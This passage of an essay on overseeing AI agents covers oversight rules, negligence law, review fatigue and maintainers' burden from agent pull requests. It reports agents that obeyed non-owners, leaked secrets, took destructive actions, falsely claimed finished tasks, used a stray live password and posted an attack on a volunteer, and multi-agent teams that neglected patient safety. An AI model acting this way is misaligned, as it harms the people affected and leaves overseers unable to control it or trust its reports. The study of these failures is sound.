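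Releasing a package deserves the strictest supervision because it cannot be fully undone. The JavaScript registry npm generally lets an owner withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it, but withdrawing it does not remove it from computers that have already installed it.

An agent can safely draft code unsupervised only if its tools are as limited as the operator thinks. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found a password that worked on the live one. It is therefore better to enforce these levels of supervision through accounts and permissions than through instructions. If an agent's account can save a draft but can't publish it, the draft has to wait for approval, whatever instructions are in the agent's personality file.

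### What official texts ask for

Singapore's guidance is similar. IMDA published version 1.5 of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. According to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), IMDA treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in risk. IMDA also prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, and does not consider every task suitable for an agent.

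IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a reviewer rejects only 1 per cent of posts, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. One way to tell is to include some drafts with known faults, as airport security tests its staff with images of weapons. If the reviewer catches 15 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 75 per cent.

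The framework is guidance for organisations, and a hobbyist could ignore it without breaking any law. A court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust them, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Neither date matters much for a case like matplotlib's, because contributing to open-source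 software is not a listed use and the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer.

In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards and best practices for using agents securely. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these should cover how organisations verify what agents do on their systems. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the sponsors are mainly worried that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks.

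The bill would tell NIST to write standards, and it is about organisations protecting their own networks. That falls well short of licensing agents, so Gottheimer oversold the bill when he told reporters that it puts "a driver's license on every AI agent" (quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). It would help a company like Hugging Face more than it would help a volunteer whom somebody else's agent has insulted on a public website. Like the liability bills, it will lapse unless the present Congress passes it.

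### Why human review fails

All these texts assume that the person supervising will notice when something goes wrong. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that people often fail to notice.

One reason supervision can fail is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence against it. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Everyone followed it, including those who had seen it malfunction, although there was a clearly marked exit. Another reason is that people watching a reliable system gradually stop paying attention, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, its automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes.

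These are physical emergencies with little time to think, so they are an imperfect guide to how an operator would review a blog draft. An ordinarily alert operator could see that an essay calling a volunteer insecure might cause trouble. Automation bias is a bigger problem with code, where the fault may be subtle and the agent has usually been right before.

Fatigue affects both kinds of review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. In the periods of high use, the median pull request spent more than five times as long in review, and 31.3 per cent more were merged without review. One would expect this if reviewers were overwhelmed and began letting changes through unchecked. But Faros AI sells to this market, and Treude and Baltes point out that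 some developers now review code in conversation with an agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request.

When a reviewer misses something, they may get all the blame, like the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash. Elish developed her idea of the "moral crumple zone" partly from two earlier accidents, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France Flight 447, where much of the public criticism fell on the human operators. Htin adds the example of social workers who use software to predict risks to children. If they override it and a child is hurt, people will say they ignored the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people will blame them for the discrimination.

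A maintainer fits the description much better than MJ Rathbun's operator does. A maintainer who reviews an agent's faulty change while tired and merges it is the last human to touch the code, and their name is in the project's history. They did not choose the agent, write its instructions or decide how many changes it would send. A junior employee whom a company names as responsible for a hundred agents would be in a similar position.

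### Htin's proposal and the replies to it

Htin concludes that courts should stop asking whether a human was present and ask whether the human could realistically do the job. In terms of the Hand formula, the cost of a precaution becomes practically infinite when nobody can carry it out. A doctor can't check an AI that finds tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye. Htin would therefore replace a vague duty to watch with three sets of duties:

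- **Deployers** would have to design the work around human abilities. For example, a judge might have to write down their own reasoning before seeing a risk score, so that the score doesn't anchor them. Staff would also practise dealing with the system's failures.
- **Developers** would have to show that they had followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer had been negligent unless it could produce that proof.
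- **Both** would have to keep monitoring the system and report failures to a central database. Once a failure was in the database often enough, nobody could call it unforeseeable.

The third proposal is the most useful for shared projects because a public database would weaken the excuse that few agents had attacked a maintainer.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that if people can't supervise these systems reliably, those who profit from them should pay for the harm, regardless of how good the supervision was. Htin answers that strict liability would burden innovation and threaten open-source developers, and that it suits a fixed product better than a system that changes after release. A continuing duty to monitor does deal with such changes well, but it would still leave an injured stranger with nothing from a company that had fully met the standard.

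A developer could document every step of NIST's framework and still release a model that looks for stray passwords. Htin treats compliance as strong evidence of reasonable care, but a court could ask what the tests found as well as whether anyone ran them. Htin also overstates the support from the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which technical complexity alone does not create a presumption against the manufacturer.

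None of this helps MJ Rathbun's operator much, because Htin's argument is strongest where the machine perceives something that the human can't, and anyone can read a blog post. Adding friction could still be useful here. Before approving a post, the operator could be required to type the name of each person it criticises and the source for each factual claim. That would take a minute or two and be hard to do without reading the post.

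### What happened when researchers tested OpenClaw agents

An operator could instead tell the agent to ask for help when it needs to. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, give some reason to doubt that this works. In early 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

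The researchers describe eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems and passed unsafe habits to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The researchers concluded that the agents could carry out small tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over to a person.

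This makes "when in doubt, ask" a weak safeguard, because the agent has to recognise the doubtful cases. It also means an operator reviewing an agent's work afterwards should check the files and logs, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

The study shows that these failures are possible, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers were looking for failures and had no reason to count the days without them. The agents also resisted some of the attacks. They ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work independently, and they kept asking their owners for instructions even when told to act alone. The scheduler was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this. Still, the finding suggests that MJ Rathbun was independent in good part because its operator had told it to schedule nearly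 everything and to stop asking.

### Whether agents can supervise one another

Nobody can read everything that a hundred agents write. Agents can check each other's work instead, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this can go badly wrong.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating someone cost $4,000 and discharging them cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the first goal. The lowest possible average cost was then

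(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and money. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same Claude model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Operators therefore can't predict how a team of identical agents will behave by testing one of them.

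Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Each coding agent kept to its own part. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or fix the problem when they did notice.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the agents were instructed to look for safety problems. The table shows results for other arrangements on the sepsis task, averaged across the models.

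| Arrangement | Increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Part of the increase explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
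| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification, by contrast, seems to have worked by making all the agents more cautious in their own decisions.

There are reasons to be cautious about the explanation. Another AI model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested or noticed anything, and on the news task these behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. The researchers also used only Claude models. Still, the advice is easy to follow. Someone running several agents in a shared project could make one of them responsible for everything the others send to outsiders, let it block their posts, and write down what the agents may not do. The agent in charge would still be software, so a person would have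 to answer for its mistakes.

### Who checks the code when the operator doesn't

If the operator doesn't check an agent's code, the project's maintainers have to. Agents now open about 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub. (Treude and Baltes date the figure to June 2026, while AI & I, a podcast that interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, dates it to March.) Many of these presumably go to the operators' own projects, where nobody else has to read them.

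This may be why estimates of quality vary so widely. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found that people merged 68.4 per cent of the pull requests from GitHub's own Copilot agent over eight weeks in 2026. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the figure for agent-assisted requests at 83.8 per cent. But *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.41 per cent for bug fixes that agents proposed. The fairest comparison is between agents and humans within the same popular projects. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that maintainers of these projects accept agents' requests less often than humans'.

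It is also unclear how much of this work anyone reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review. In the projects examined for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 per cent for humans' pull requests. The samples differ, and some of the reviewers may have been bots.

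In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for the worst cases, pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. They found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers merged only 11 and closed 90 per cent by hand. Only 13.9 per cent of the contributors had said at the start that they used AI.

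Those requests came from just 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for about 42 per cent of the requests. Many maintainers probably close bad requests without labelling them, so the true number is higher, but the burden seems very uneven.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used the trend from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests 294 well-known projects would receive in 2025. The projects received 6.8 per cent more than predicted, which is about 520 extra requests a week, or fewer than two per project. Nearly all the extra requests came from people who had contributed more than once, which suggests that the projects were not being flooded by strangers. The share of one-time contributors' requests that maintainers merged was 18 per cent lower than predicted, or about nine percentage points. The data don't identify which requests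 involved AI, and they come from before agents like MJ Rathbun became common.

The averages also don't show how much extra work invalid submissions create for the people who sort them. The file-transfer project cURL used to pay for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, and cURL ended the programme in January 2026. If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about six hours to between twenty and thirty.

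### Whether the extra work is itself a harm

An operator who doesn't check an agent's work may save less time than other people lose. Suppose an agent drafts ten pull requests a week. The operator needs 10 minutes to check each one and would discard six. A maintainer needs 20 minutes for each, because they don't know what the operator asked for. By not checking, the operator saves 100 minutes a week, but maintainers spend an extra 120 minutes reviewing the six that the operator would have discarded.

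| | Operator's time | Maintainers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator checks first | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Operator checks nothing | None | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

The operator saves 100 minutes and the maintainers lose 120. In general, if the operator needs *o* minutes, the maintainer needs *m*, and the operator would discard a share *d* of the requests, checking first reduces the total work when

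*o* < *d* × *m*

If the operator would discard only three of the ten, checking takes 100 minutes and saves the maintainers 60. Leaving the work to the maintainers would take less time overall, but it would treat volunteers' time as though it belonged to the operator, even though the operator, not the maintainers, chose to run the agent.

Open-source projects invite contributions, and an agent that sends good fixes to a project that welcomes them does no harm by taking up time. Human beginners also send in bad code, but maintainers put up with it partly because some beginners become maintainers, which weakens the comparison with agents. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that reviewing now feels like "free work for robots to validate their code", and others described colleagues who had withdrawn for the year because of burnout. Maintainers can close requests unread, but this also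 hurts genuine newcomers.

I think the shift is a harm when an operator ignores a project's rules or sends work they have not read, even if the code turns out to be harmless.

The law will rarely treat the time wasted by agents' requests as a harm. Each request wastes a few minutes, negligence law seldom compensates for lost time alone, and the requests come from thousands of unconnected operators. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent thousands of Intel's staff emails criticising the company. California's Supreme Court held that he had not trespassed on Intel's computers, because the emails did not damage them or stop them working, and the time employees spent reading the emails did not count.

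Projects and platforms have therefore acted on their own. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), posted two days after MJ Rathbun opened its pull request, describes a setting that lets maintainers turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. Since June, maintainers have also been able to cap how many requests an outsider can have open at once, and an agent's requests count towards its user's limit. The cap makes operators choose which work to send, a small part of the checking they should have done anyway. But it applies to each project separately, and GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* concedes that it does nothing about someone who opens requests across hundreds of projects at once.
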